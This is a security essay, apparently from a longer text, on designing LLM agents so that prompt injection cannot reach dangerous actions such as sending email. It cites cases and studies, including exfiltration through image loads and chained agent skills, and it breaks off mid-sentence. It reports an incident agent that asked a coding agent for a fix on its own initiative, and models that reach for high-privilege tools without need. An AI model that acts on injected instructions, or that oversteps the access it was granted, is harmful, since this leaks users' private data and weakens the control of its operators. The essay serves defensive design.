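# Protecting security-critical actions while accepting weaknesses elsewhere, in computer systems and LLM agents

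## The principle and the terms it needs

An old design principle in computer security is to let as few threats as possible reach the operations that could do serious harm, and to tolerate known weaknesses where no threat can reach them or where an attack would do little harm. The principle applies to any computer system, but it matters especially for LLM agents, which are large language models that work through a task by choosing and calling tools. Nobody yet knows how to make these agents immune to prompt injection, in which text planted in content the model reads can make it follow an attacker instead of its user.

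### An email assistant with five tools

As an example, consider an invented email assistant whose user asks each morning for draft replies and a summary of new mail. The assistant has five tools, which are functions the model can call.

| Tool | What it does | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Returns the text of messages | Put text in front of the model by sending an email |
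| Fetch web page | Requests a web address and returns the page | Put text in front of the model, or receive private data written into the address |
| Save draft | Stores an unsent message | Leave a misleading draft for the user to find |
| Send email | Sends a message in the user's name | Obtain private mail, or deceive the user's contacts |
| Delete email | Removes a message | Destroy records, including traces of the attack |

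Suppose an email assistant reads a stranger's message containing an ordinary question about an invoice. Below the question, white text on a white background tells the assistant to forward the user's latest messages from the bank to an outside address and then delete the stranger's email. The model follows these instructions. If the assistant can only read mail and save drafts, the user finds an odd draft to an unknown address and discards it. If it can also send mail, the attacker receives the bank messages and no one can recall them. If it can delete mail too, it also removes the evidence. The model makes the same mistake in each case, but the assistant's permissions determine whether the result is a nuisance or a breach.

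The programmer Simon Willison described almost this attack in *Prompt injection* in April 2023. In his example, an email asks an assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages and delete the traces. Attackers have since used the idea. Mascellino (2026) reported in October, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

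A designer can easily overlook a way for data to leave a system. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, January 2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. This is called exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The attack needed no "send email" tool. Superhuman's software allowed images to load from a Google domain, and forms on that domain store data that arrives inside a web request, so a request for an "image" sent the emails' contents to the attacker's form. The company has fixed the flaw. For the invented assistant, "can only save drafts" must therefore also mean that its web-page tool is removed and that displaying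 a draft loads nothing from outside.

### Why a planted instruction works

A language model takes text and produces the next token, a word or piece of a word, then repeats the step. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes a conversation with such a model as one large, growing document. In the email assistant, ordinary software starts the document with the developer's instructions and a description of the five tools, then adds the user's request. The model continues with text that names a tool, such as "read inbox". The software recognises the name, runs the function and appends the result to the document. The model then continues, perhaps with a call to "save draft".

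The stranger's email thus ends up in the same document as the user's request, and the model processes both in the same way. A developer can add a note saying that the email is for information only, but the note is also text in that document, and including it does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the site's code pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command, whatever that input contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. Language models don't internally distinguish data from instructions, so prompt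 injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers label some text in the document as the user's and some as a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied why these labels fail. They built probes that measure which speaker a model internally attributes a piece of text to, and found that this depends more on how the text sounds than on its label. A model can therefore mistake a command in a web page for the user's when it is phrased as a user would phrase it. The degree of confusion, measured before the model generated any tokens, also predicted whether an attack would succeed. If this account is right, clearer labels alone will not prevent the confusion.

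AI companies add other defences. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to ignore planted instructions, scans for attacks and often has its agents ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says that careful habits may not prevent every attack, and advises users against broad requests, such as asking an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. Such measures can lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, but a designer cannot rely on them to reduce it to zero.

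David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy flaw, an attacker with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. Programmers can fix that flaw, but on this view the model will always be open to confusion. The designer should assume that an attacker who reaches the model can do anything they could do with direct access to its tools. Protection then has to come mainly from deterministic limits, which ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. Removing the model's ability to send email is one such limit.

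### Two halves of one decision

The assistant's designer must decide what to do about a weakness in the model that no one can repair. One option is to keep the model away from all untrusted text. *Agentic AI and Security* advises readers not to let a language model read their email, which is safe but leaves the user without an assistant. The other option is to accept the weakness and focus on protecting the few tools that could do real damage. Consumer advice has started to make the same distinction. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, called inbox access helpful but warned against letting the AI send messages without approval.

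Defensive effort is limited, so protecting some things closely means protecting others loosely. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (2020) lists the most important things to do for security, beginning with working out what really needs protection and then lowering one's aspirations for the rest. Wagner (2021) makes a similar point in *Security Principles*, a set of university lecture notes, arguing that nobody should buy a $10,000 firewall to protect $1,000 worth of trade secrets.

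Security often takes more of users' time and attention than money. In the 2009 essay *Usable Security*, Lampson counts mostly the time that users lose to passwords, warnings and workarounds, and observes that tight security tends to bring work to a halt and then give way to weak security. If the email assistant asked for confirmation before saving every draft, it would use up the attention that the user needs when confirming that a message should be sent. Leaving drafts loosely guarded therefore helps make strict checks on sending workable.

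Whether an action can be undone helps determine how much effort to spend protecting it. Lampson notes that systems that keep track of money rely heavily on detecting and undoing bad changes, but that an action no one can undo, such as a wire transfer abroad, needs much more care beforehand. With email, a user can discard a draft but cannot take back a sent message, and can reverse a deletion only if the mail system keeps removed messages in a recoverable folder.

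Choosing which weaknesses to tolerate requires knowledge that designers usually lack. Lampson concedes that the chance of a breach, its cost and the cost of preventing it are usually unknown, and that people seldom try to estimate them. A decision to tolerate a weakness can therefore be wrong. But spreading effort evenly also rests on an estimate, that every operation matters equally, which is plainly false for an assistant that can both save drafts and send mail. David C also suggests a limit on what to tolerate, writing that a system that cannot bear the risk remaining after its safeguards may be a poor use for a language model.

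### Definitions

A weakness is a flaw that someone could exploit if a threat reached it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a widely used catalogue of software and hardware flaws, distinguishes a weakness from a vulnerability. A weakness is a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, while a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. Whether a weakness can be accepted depends on those circumstances. A model that cannot reliably separate instructions from data has this weakness in every job, but it does little damage where the model reads no untrusted text or has no tools that could do harm.

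The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could cause harm through an information system. The definition covers accidents as well as attackers. The stranger's hidden line is a threat to the email user, and so is the possibility that the model misreads "clear out the newsletters" and deletes a contract.

Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is, as in NIST's entry *risk*. Lampson writes the loss from breaches as a product:

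expected loss = chance of a breach × cost of dealing with it

Removing the "send email" action lowers the risk by reducing the harm likely to result when the model follows a planted instruction, even though the model is just as likely to follow it.

The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or influence what the system does, a definition close to NIST's entry *attack surface*. For the assistant, these points include the inbox and every fetched page, where data enters, and sent mail and web requests, where it leaves. Analysts can measure an attack surface, but what its points lead to matters as much as their number. A weakness or an action is reachable if attacker-controlled input can get to it in the deployed system. A security-critical action is one that could do serious or irreversible harm if an attacker or a mistake triggered it.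 Sending is the clearest example among the five tools.

A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parties with different permissions. MITRE uses a similar term, "control sphere", for the set of resources and behaviours open to one actor or to a group under the same restrictions. Vulnerabilities can arise when a program fails to enforce a sphere's boundary, or when someone has defined the sphere too broadly. For example, anyone may send a message to the user's inbox, but only the user may send mail in the user's name. Prompt injection lets a stranger cross that boundary by getting the assistant to send mail as the user.

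Least privilege means giving each program, user or agent only the permissions its task needs. For example, an assistant that only has to draft messages does not need permission to send them.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to leave a known risk untreated. NIST lists accepting a risk alongside avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it, and describes the choice among them as intentional and informed. Open Security Architecture's *RA-07 Risk Response*, which reproduces a US government security control, adds that acceptance requires a justification. Overlooking a risk therefore doesn't count as accepting it. For example, a team has accepted the risk of stray drafts if its responsible manager signs a note saying that planted text may produce unwanted drafts, that the user reads every draft, and that the decision lapses if anyone adds a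 way to send them.

### Where the two halves come from

The protective half was already well developed in 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered the principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of the principles, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit when a question of misuse comes up. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

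Another of the eight principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try forbidden things. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is feasible only if the mechanism is small.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. The 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords might be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second exhausts them in under half a second. They thought the idea fitted computers imperfectly, since an attacker can often skip the search and look for a mistake in the implementation, and no one can reliably say how long that will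 take. The effort is even harder to estimate for prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase a planted instruction endlessly. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only briefly about tolerating weaknesses, saying that a design that violates a principle needs a review to make sure the resulting problem is either addressed or unimportant.

*Accountability and Freedom* (Lampson, 2005) proposes a design that tolerates weaknesses by giving each user two computers, which could be virtual machines on the same hardware. The green computer is locked down, holds the data and work the user cares about, and accepts input only from accountable sources, meaning sources that someone can punish for misbehaviour. The red computer is for everything else, such as games and dubious web pages. It holds nothing important, and the user resets it whenever it becomes corrupted. Its weaknesses can remain unfixed because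 an attacker who exploits them gains little and a reset undoes the damage.

In *Lockdown*, Vasudevan, Parno and colleagues later built a working system of this type. They reasoned that people perform sensitive tasks such as banking only occasionally and need strong protection only for those tasks. The system runs one environment at a time. The green environment executes only approved programs and communicates only with trusted sites, so even a corrupted program there could leak data only to sites the user already trusts. The red environment ran at close to normal speed, with an average overhead of 3% for memory and 2–7% for disk operations. Switching took 13 to 31 seconds, and the team left open whether users would tolerate the wait.

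In his 2009 essay, Lampson admitted that no one knew how to give users some control over the flow of information between red and green without losing too much security. This was a harder problem for his proposal than speed. A person can bank on the green machine and play games on the red one, but email from the bank and from strangers arrives in the same inbox. An assistant that reads the whole inbox and can also send email takes text from the red side and acts on it with green permissions.

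## Finding the critical actions and the paths that lead to them

A designer who wants to keep strangers' text away from an assistant's dangerous actions first has to know which actions are dangerous and how the text could reach them. The list of tools is the obvious place to start, but it is not enough, because the harm an action can do depends on where it takes effect and on which other tools the model can combine it with.

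### Sorting actions by harm

The harm an action can do depends on its scope as well as on whether anyone can undo it. Deleting one newsletter is a small loss, but a delete tool that accepts a list of messages can also empty the mailbox. Harm also depends on who sees the effect, because a user can quietly correct a mistake no one else has seen. Finally, most actions use someone's identity. People who receive a message from the email assistant see the user's name and trust it accordingly.

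| Tool | Can anyone undo it? | Scope of one call | Who sees the effect | Identity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Nothing to undo | Every message the tool returns | The model | The user's |
| Fetch web page | No, once the request has left | One address, which can contain copied text | The site's operator | The user's, if logged in to the site |
| Save draft | Yes | One message | The user | The user's, but only if sent |
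| Send email | No | Every recipient | The recipients | The user's |
| Delete email | Only if the mail system keeps deleted messages | Every message selected | Nobody, until the user looks for it | The user's |

Sending does badly on every count, and fetching a page is riskier than its name suggests.

Companies need a version of this exercise that they can run on any proposed agent. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (July 2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, sets out the four questions that the company's reviewers ask. The email assistant's answers would be worrying:

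1. *What untrusted content does the agent take in?* Anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter counts, so the answer is every incoming message and every web page.
2. *What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?* It can send and delete mail as the user.
3. *What is the blast radius?* This means how much could be damaged or disclosed if the agent went wrong, which Clinton estimates as scope multiplied by severity. Here it is the whole mailbox, including any financial or medical mail.
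4. *What can the organisation observe?* Investigators need to tell the agent's actions from the user's. A mail log that lists both under the user's name doesn't let them.

The question of identity is partly a question of who is accountable for the result. Clinton describes two cases where this is clear. A service account does one narrow job under its own name, and an employee at a keyboard is accountable for whatever happens under their credentials. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's permissions in systems that the person is not watching, as when an email assistant answers mail overnight.

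Anthropic asked the same questions about an agent that helps its engineers respond to production failures. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's Slack and draft a report afterwards. The reviewers decided that it took in no untrusted content and could write only new documents and messages. The worst outcome they could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. Every action also went to a central security log, where anything unexpected would surface within minutes.

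In November 2025 the team moved the agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause, noticed that no engineer had arrived, and used Slack to ask a coding agent for a fix. A person reviewed the change before it reached production. Clinton concludes that the controls worked, and that designers should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

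The original list of actions was also incomplete. A Slack message appeared there as text for people to read, but another agent was reading Slack too, so a message could start a code change. Listing actions therefore requires tracing each output to whatever acts on it.

Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero when an agent takes in no untrusted content. That seems too low for an agent that can take irreversible actions, since a model can misread an honest request. It is also hard to be sure that an agent takes in no untrusted content. Server logs, for instance, often record text that outsiders supply, such as the URL a visitor requested.

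### Why a tool's name is not enough

Suppose a coding agent has a tool that uploads code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. Engineers upload to the company's private repository many times a day. Using the same tool to upload the same files to a public repository would publish the company's code, along with any passwords left in it. Marking the whole tool as safe would permit this leak, but ordinary work would be interrupted all day if the designer marked every upload as critical. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions into tiers that receive different amounts of checking.

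The risk of an operation depends on the code around it as well as on what the operation does. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three agent tools that all run a command on the computer. A search for dangerous operations would flag all three equally, but they handle the model's text differently. The first puts the text straight into the command. The second overwrites it with a fixed value, so the model cannot influence what runs. The third uses the text only if it is on an allowlist, a list of permitted items.

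Cui ran such a search on 67 repositories of agent software and found 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, such as running commands, writing files and contacting other computers. The analysis found evidence that input from the agent or from outside might influence 41% of these operations, and it found a possible guard for 13%. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure to the developers. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of protections or the conditions of use. Cui did not choose these cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often such operations are vulnerable. They do show that an operation listed as dangerous is worth inspecting, but that the listing alone is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

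### Measuring exposure

Microsoft's security staff had to compare the exposure of whole operating systems two decades before anyone built an email agent. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) starts from the premise that nobody can predict which features will have flaws. Switching off unneeded features protects against undiscovered flaws, because an attacker cannot exploit a feature that is not running.

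To measure progress, Howard's group used old vulnerabilities to list 17 kinds of opening that attackers had used in Windows, including open network connections, services running with full system privileges, enabled guest accounts and weak file permissions. The group weighted each kind from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half as much. Adding Microsoft's web server to the 2003 system raised its score only to 188.8, whereas an add-on pack that included a web server had raised the older Windows NT 4 from 316.9 to 597.9. Turning on the Windows XP firewall, which stops many attackers from reaching flaws but doesn't repair them, cut that system's score from 189.5 to 124.4.

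Howard called the result "attackability" and warned that it does not measure code quality and is meaningful only for comparing similar products. Developers could also game it by putting many functions behind one counted opening. Developers building agents can easily do this by accident. An agent whose only tool runs any command would have a shorter tool list than the email assistant but could do far more damage.

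In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three kinds of opening and made the idea more formal. They argued that counting known bugs misses the undiscovered ones, and that counting security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is set up. They also distinguished an attack's targets, which are the programs or data the attacker wants to control, from its enablers, which the attacker uses to reach them. The same component can be a target in one attack and an enabler in another. In the email assistant, "read inbox" is an enabler when a planted message causes the assistant to send an email.

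A later metric replaced Howard's hand-made list with a general procedure. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, counted three kinds of resource:

- methods, the pieces of a program's code through which data enters or leaves
- channels, such as network connections
- untrusted data items, such as files that both the program and an attacker can use

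The contribution of each resource is a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access an attacker must first obtain. On the team's scale, a method running with full administrator ("root") privileges scored 5 for damage. Its contribution was 5 if anyone could use it without logging in (effort 1) and 1.67 if it required a login (effort 3). The team totaled the contributions for each kind of resource and compared two mail servers of similar size, Courier and Cyrus.

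| Kind of resource | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 72.13 | 66.50 |

Courier's channel score is 2.25, because two network channels open to anyone contributed 1 each and a local channel that required a login contributed 1/4. Cyrus had one more open network channel. The published counts and weights for Courier's methods add up to 473.67, not the reported 522.00, but Courier's total is larger than Cyrus's either way. The team did not combine the three scores into a single verdict. An administrator worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine should prefer Cyrus, while one worried about open channels should prefer Courier.

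The weights are judgements, and the result sometimes depends on them. Manadhata and colleagues also compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, under many different weightings. With small gaps between the values for successive privilege levels and large gaps for access levels, ProFTPD had the smaller attack surface, at 349.7 against 444.6 for Wu-FTPD. With large privilege gaps and moderate access gaps, ProFTPD had the larger one, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. For the mail servers, by contrast, Courier's methods scored higher under almost every weighting because Courier had many more methods.

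The metric does not measure code quality, so a high score does not mean the code has many flaws. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and the damage estimates covered technical harm but not financial loss. Despite these limits, *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio to compute a score between 0 and 1.

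For agents, the most serious omission from a sum is which resources connect to which. An assistant that only reads mail and another that only sends it have the same tools between them as a single assistant that does both, so they would add up to the same score. But unless something passes text between the two separate assistants, a stranger's message can trigger a sent email only in the single one.

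### Tracing paths from sources to sinks

Source-sink analysis looks for paths from sources, where untrusted data enters a system, to sinks, which are operations that become harmful if that data influences them. In ordinary code, an analyst marks a value that comes from outside, follows it through each assignment and function call, and checks whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command.

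OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the method to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, such as a web page or an email, and a sink, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. Outside researchers reported one example in 2025, a planted email that reads like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. Its action items include a request for an employee's name and address, and it says the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

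The email contains no obviously malicious string, and OpenAI reports that filters that classify incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed. Detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An attempt to send information out is easier to recognise, so ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. A designer who has found the sink can put a check there without first identifying every hostile email.

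Tracing a path through an agent is harder than tracing one through ordinary code, because the model chooses the next tool at run time. No line in the email assistant's program copies the text of a message into the address of a web request. The analyst has to assume that anything the model reads could influence anything it writes, and then check which tools the program lets it call.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, automated this reasoning. Their program reads an agent's source code and draws a graph of its agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. The edges show which parts belong together, which agent can call which tool or hand work to which other agent, and where information can flow. The program reports a risk when a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* meet three conditions:

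1. Information from *p* can reach *a*, possibly through other agents or shared memory.
2. The program's control flow allows *a* to reach *c*.
3. *a* can pass information into the arguments of *c*, such as the recipient and text of an email.

All three are necessary. An agent may read hostile text and have no sensitive tool, or it may call a sensitive tool that takes no arguments from the model. Wang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a research agent that can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email. Neither agent has both tools, but the handover and a shared memory connect them, so a web page could influence an email. An approval rule guards the email tool and appears in the graph as a node on the path.

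The published test starts from prompts and instructions. The email assistant's user is trusted, so text that a tool returns would be a more useful starting point. The graph already includes the flow from tool to agent, so an analyst could run the same test from there.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it flagged risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. The most common risk was sending data outside, in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42 and running commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one. They checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 correct. They also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine missed risks, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers or connected tools while the agent was running.

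Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a genuine path but a sink that the researchers judged harmless: 13 involved reading local files, seven involved read-only database queries and five involved restricted calculators. The program was therefore better at finding paths than at identifying harmful sinks. Whether some of these sinks are harmless also depends on what else the agent can do. Reading a private file does little harm if the contents go no further, but an agent that can also send data externally could leak them.

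### Clean skills that become unsafe together

Online marketplaces for agent skills make such combinations common. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when it needs them. Users often install skills by different developers together. Marketplaces such as ClawHub scan each skill for malicious content before labelling it clean. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent passes the output of one clean skill to another.

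The KnotScryer system summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect. It connects two skills only if the agent can see the output of one and supply it as input to the other, the data types match, and the skills' files contain evidence for the connection. It then searches for chains that carry private data to an outside destination, or untrusted content to an operation such as running code. It drops any chain that passes through a cleaning step or an explicit authorisation. Finally, it replays the chain with a marker in place of the data, and a language model judges whether a plausible task could combine the steps.

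Among 13,598 clean skills, KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains. The researchers attacked every chain in an isolated network, using nine combinations of three agent frameworks and three models. They planted text only in the outside content that the first skill would read, gave the agent a general task that would trigger that skill, and allowed up to two attempts. On average, the attacks succeeded on 79.2% of the chains. In 84 chains (13.7%), a Cisco scanner had labelled every skill safe. Most of the others included at least one skill that the scanner had flagged, but users can't tell from a warning about one skill which combination to avoid.

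The requirements about what the agent can see and control greatly reduce the number of paths to examine. Among 1,062 popular skills, a simpler method that matched risk labels produced 829,462 suspicious pairings, while KnotScryer produced 13 chains. With the same model, attacks worked for 16.5% of a random sample of 500 of those pairings and for 85.6% of KnotScryer's 612 chains. A designer who treats every combination as dangerous would therefore spend most of the effort on paths that agents rarely follow.

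One of the team's demonstrations closely resembles the email assistant. An agent had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. The inbox held a message from a chief financial officer with contract amounts, and a phishing email that asked for the audit-related mail. When the user asked the agent to check the emails and handle what was needed, it sent the contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. After the researchers removed the sending skill, the agent refused to send anything.

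The phishing email named the sending skill, so this attacker knew what the user had installed. A real attacker might have to guess, although "send an email" is an easy guess for an email assistant. Li and colleagues don't claim to have found every dangerous chain, because nobody knows how many exist.

### A map of the email assistant

The same method can be applied by hand on paper to an agent with five tools. The diagram lists the agent's possible inputs on the left and the things its actions can affect on the right.

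```
stranger's email --> read inbox -----+            +--> send email -----> any recipient
private mail ------> read inbox -----+--> model --+--> fetch web page -> any web server
web page ----------> fetch web page -+            +--> delete email ---> the mailbox

+--> save draft -----> the user
```

The stranger's email and the web page are sources of untrusted text. An attacker wants the private mail, which enters the model through the same tool as the stranger's email. "Fetch web page" appears on both sides because it brings text in and sends an address out.

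| Path | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Stranger's email → model → send email | Private mail, or a false message in the user's name |
| Stranger's email → model → fetch web page | Private mail, copied into the requested address |
| Web page → model → send email | A false message in the user's name, and private mail if the model has read any |
| Either source → model → delete email | Destroyed records |
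| Either source → model → save draft | A misleading draft, harmful if the user sends it |

"Send email" is critical regardless of the assistant's other tools, because the assistant can misunderstand a request and send an email even without an attacker. "Delete email" is also critical if the mail system keeps no copies. "Read inbox" and "fetch web page" become critical when an assistant has both, even though their names suggest only reading. A stranger can then extract private messages, which neither tool allows alone because the inbox tool can't send data out and the web tool can't access mail.

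A designer who concentrates on sending email can easily overlook this pair. For an email agent that uses web search results, Clinton recommends allowing only drafts unless a person reviews the message. This protects the paths that end in "send email" but not the path from the inbox to a web request, which needs a separate limit on the web addresses the assistant can contact.

"Save draft" could also create a loop. If the inbox tool returns drafts along with received mail, a planted instruction that the assistant saves in a draft comes back as input later, even after the user has deleted the original email. The designer has to check whether the tool returns drafts, since its name doesn't make that clear.

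A map drawn from the tool list can also miss routes through the surrounding software. The attack on Superhuman relied on the email program loading an image, which no tool list would have included. KnotScryer similarly misses communication between skills that passes through shared files or external state instead of through the model. The designer should therefore add to the map whatever displays the assistant's drafts, stores its files or reads its messages. Even then, finding no path to a particular flaw on the map is weaker evidence than demonstrating that attackers cannot reach it.

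## Removing tools and permissions a task does not need

The most direct way to protect a security-critical action is to remove it. If the email assistant has no "send email" tool and no other way to send mail, text planted by a stranger cannot make it send anything. Programmers used this approach long before agents existed, including for programs that need dangerous permissions for a small part of their work.

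### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs administrator ("root") privileges to check passwords, use the machine's secret key and start a session as any user. Originally, the process that held these privileges also interpreted everything strangers sent, so a single programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the server into two processes in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

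A large unprivileged process handles the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. For anything that needs privileges, it must send a request to a small privileged process called the monitor, which accepts only a short list of requests. The list changes as the login proceeds. At the start, the unprivileged process can request a signature on the data that proves the server's identity, but no request returns the secret key. Later it can request a check of whether the username is valid, and then of whether the password is correct. If it makes a request that the current stage does not allow, the monitor shuts down.

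After Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged processes, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. They examined five flaws that had let attackers gain root privileges and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. One was an arithmetic error in the code that processes network packets, which now runs in the unprivileged process. Another was in an outside compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. Some of the five were unknown when the team built the split, so it could not have been tailored to them. The work changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000 and caused no noticeable slowdown. According to the notes distributed with OpenSSH, privilege separation is now mandatory.

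The split fixed none of these flaws. An attacker could still take over the unprivileged process and use it to waste the machine's resources or open local network connections. The designers tolerated errors in two-thirds of the code so that they could audit the other third more closely.

An agent can have the same structure. The model takes the place of the unprivileged process, ordinary software holds the mail account's credentials, and the tool list defines which of that software's operations the model may call.

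### Why an agent's permissions are harder to choose

OpenSSH's developers could write a fixed list of requests because every login needs the same few operations. Similarly, a phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no developer who knows its task in advance. The user gives the agent its task in a sentence, and the permissions it needs depend on that sentence.

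They give the example of a browser agent that a programmer tells to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers manage code and discuss problems. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. No one could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write comments. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, but the agent would lose its earlier work. If the system keeps the memory, it has to choose the new permissions while the memory still contains untrusted text from the issue.

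The email assistant has the same difficulty. "Summarise today's mail" needs only the inbox tool, while "reply to Dana and send it" also needs the sending tool. A fixed tool list that covers both requests leaves the sending tool available while the assistant summarises strangers' messages.

### Whether models choose the narrower tool themselves

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a designer can provide every tool and rely on the model to pick the least powerful one that works. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete it. For a question about a calendar, for example, a narrow tool might read only the calendar while a broader one could also read emails and files. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent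 had up to five turns.

Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but even the better models used high-privilege tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Although the measure is strict, because it counts a switch as unnecessary if any low-privilege tool is untried, a connection error is still a poor reason to use administrator access.

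General safety training did not reliably reduce models' unnecessary use of powerful tools. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low privileges helped less once tools began to fail. Training aimed at this habit worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%, but that is still far too high for a designer to leave a dangerous tool available and trust the model not to use it.

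### Choosing the tools for each step

Software outside the model can make the choice instead. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that, before deployment, lists the agent's tools from its code and runs the agent to confirm what each tool does. It then labels each tool by risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

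While the agent works, the system looks at the tool calls that the model proposes at each step:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the model keeps access to every low-risk tool.
- If all are high-risk, the model gets only those tools.
- If the proposal mixes the two, the model gets only the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

These rules alone would not stop a planted instruction to send an email, because if the model proposed only that call, they would give it the sending tool. A second language model therefore judges each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. A model writes that summary partly from tool outputs, so an attacker might still influence the judge indirectly.

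The team tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 629 versions of them with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed 77.1% of the ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%. The progress summaries probably explain much of this gain, since the agent completed significantly fewer tasks without them. Running the agent with the system took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much as running it without.

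### Hiding a tool until its use is authorised

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use fixed rules instead of a judge. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, the model cannot see a dangerous tool until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorised it. The method works as follows:

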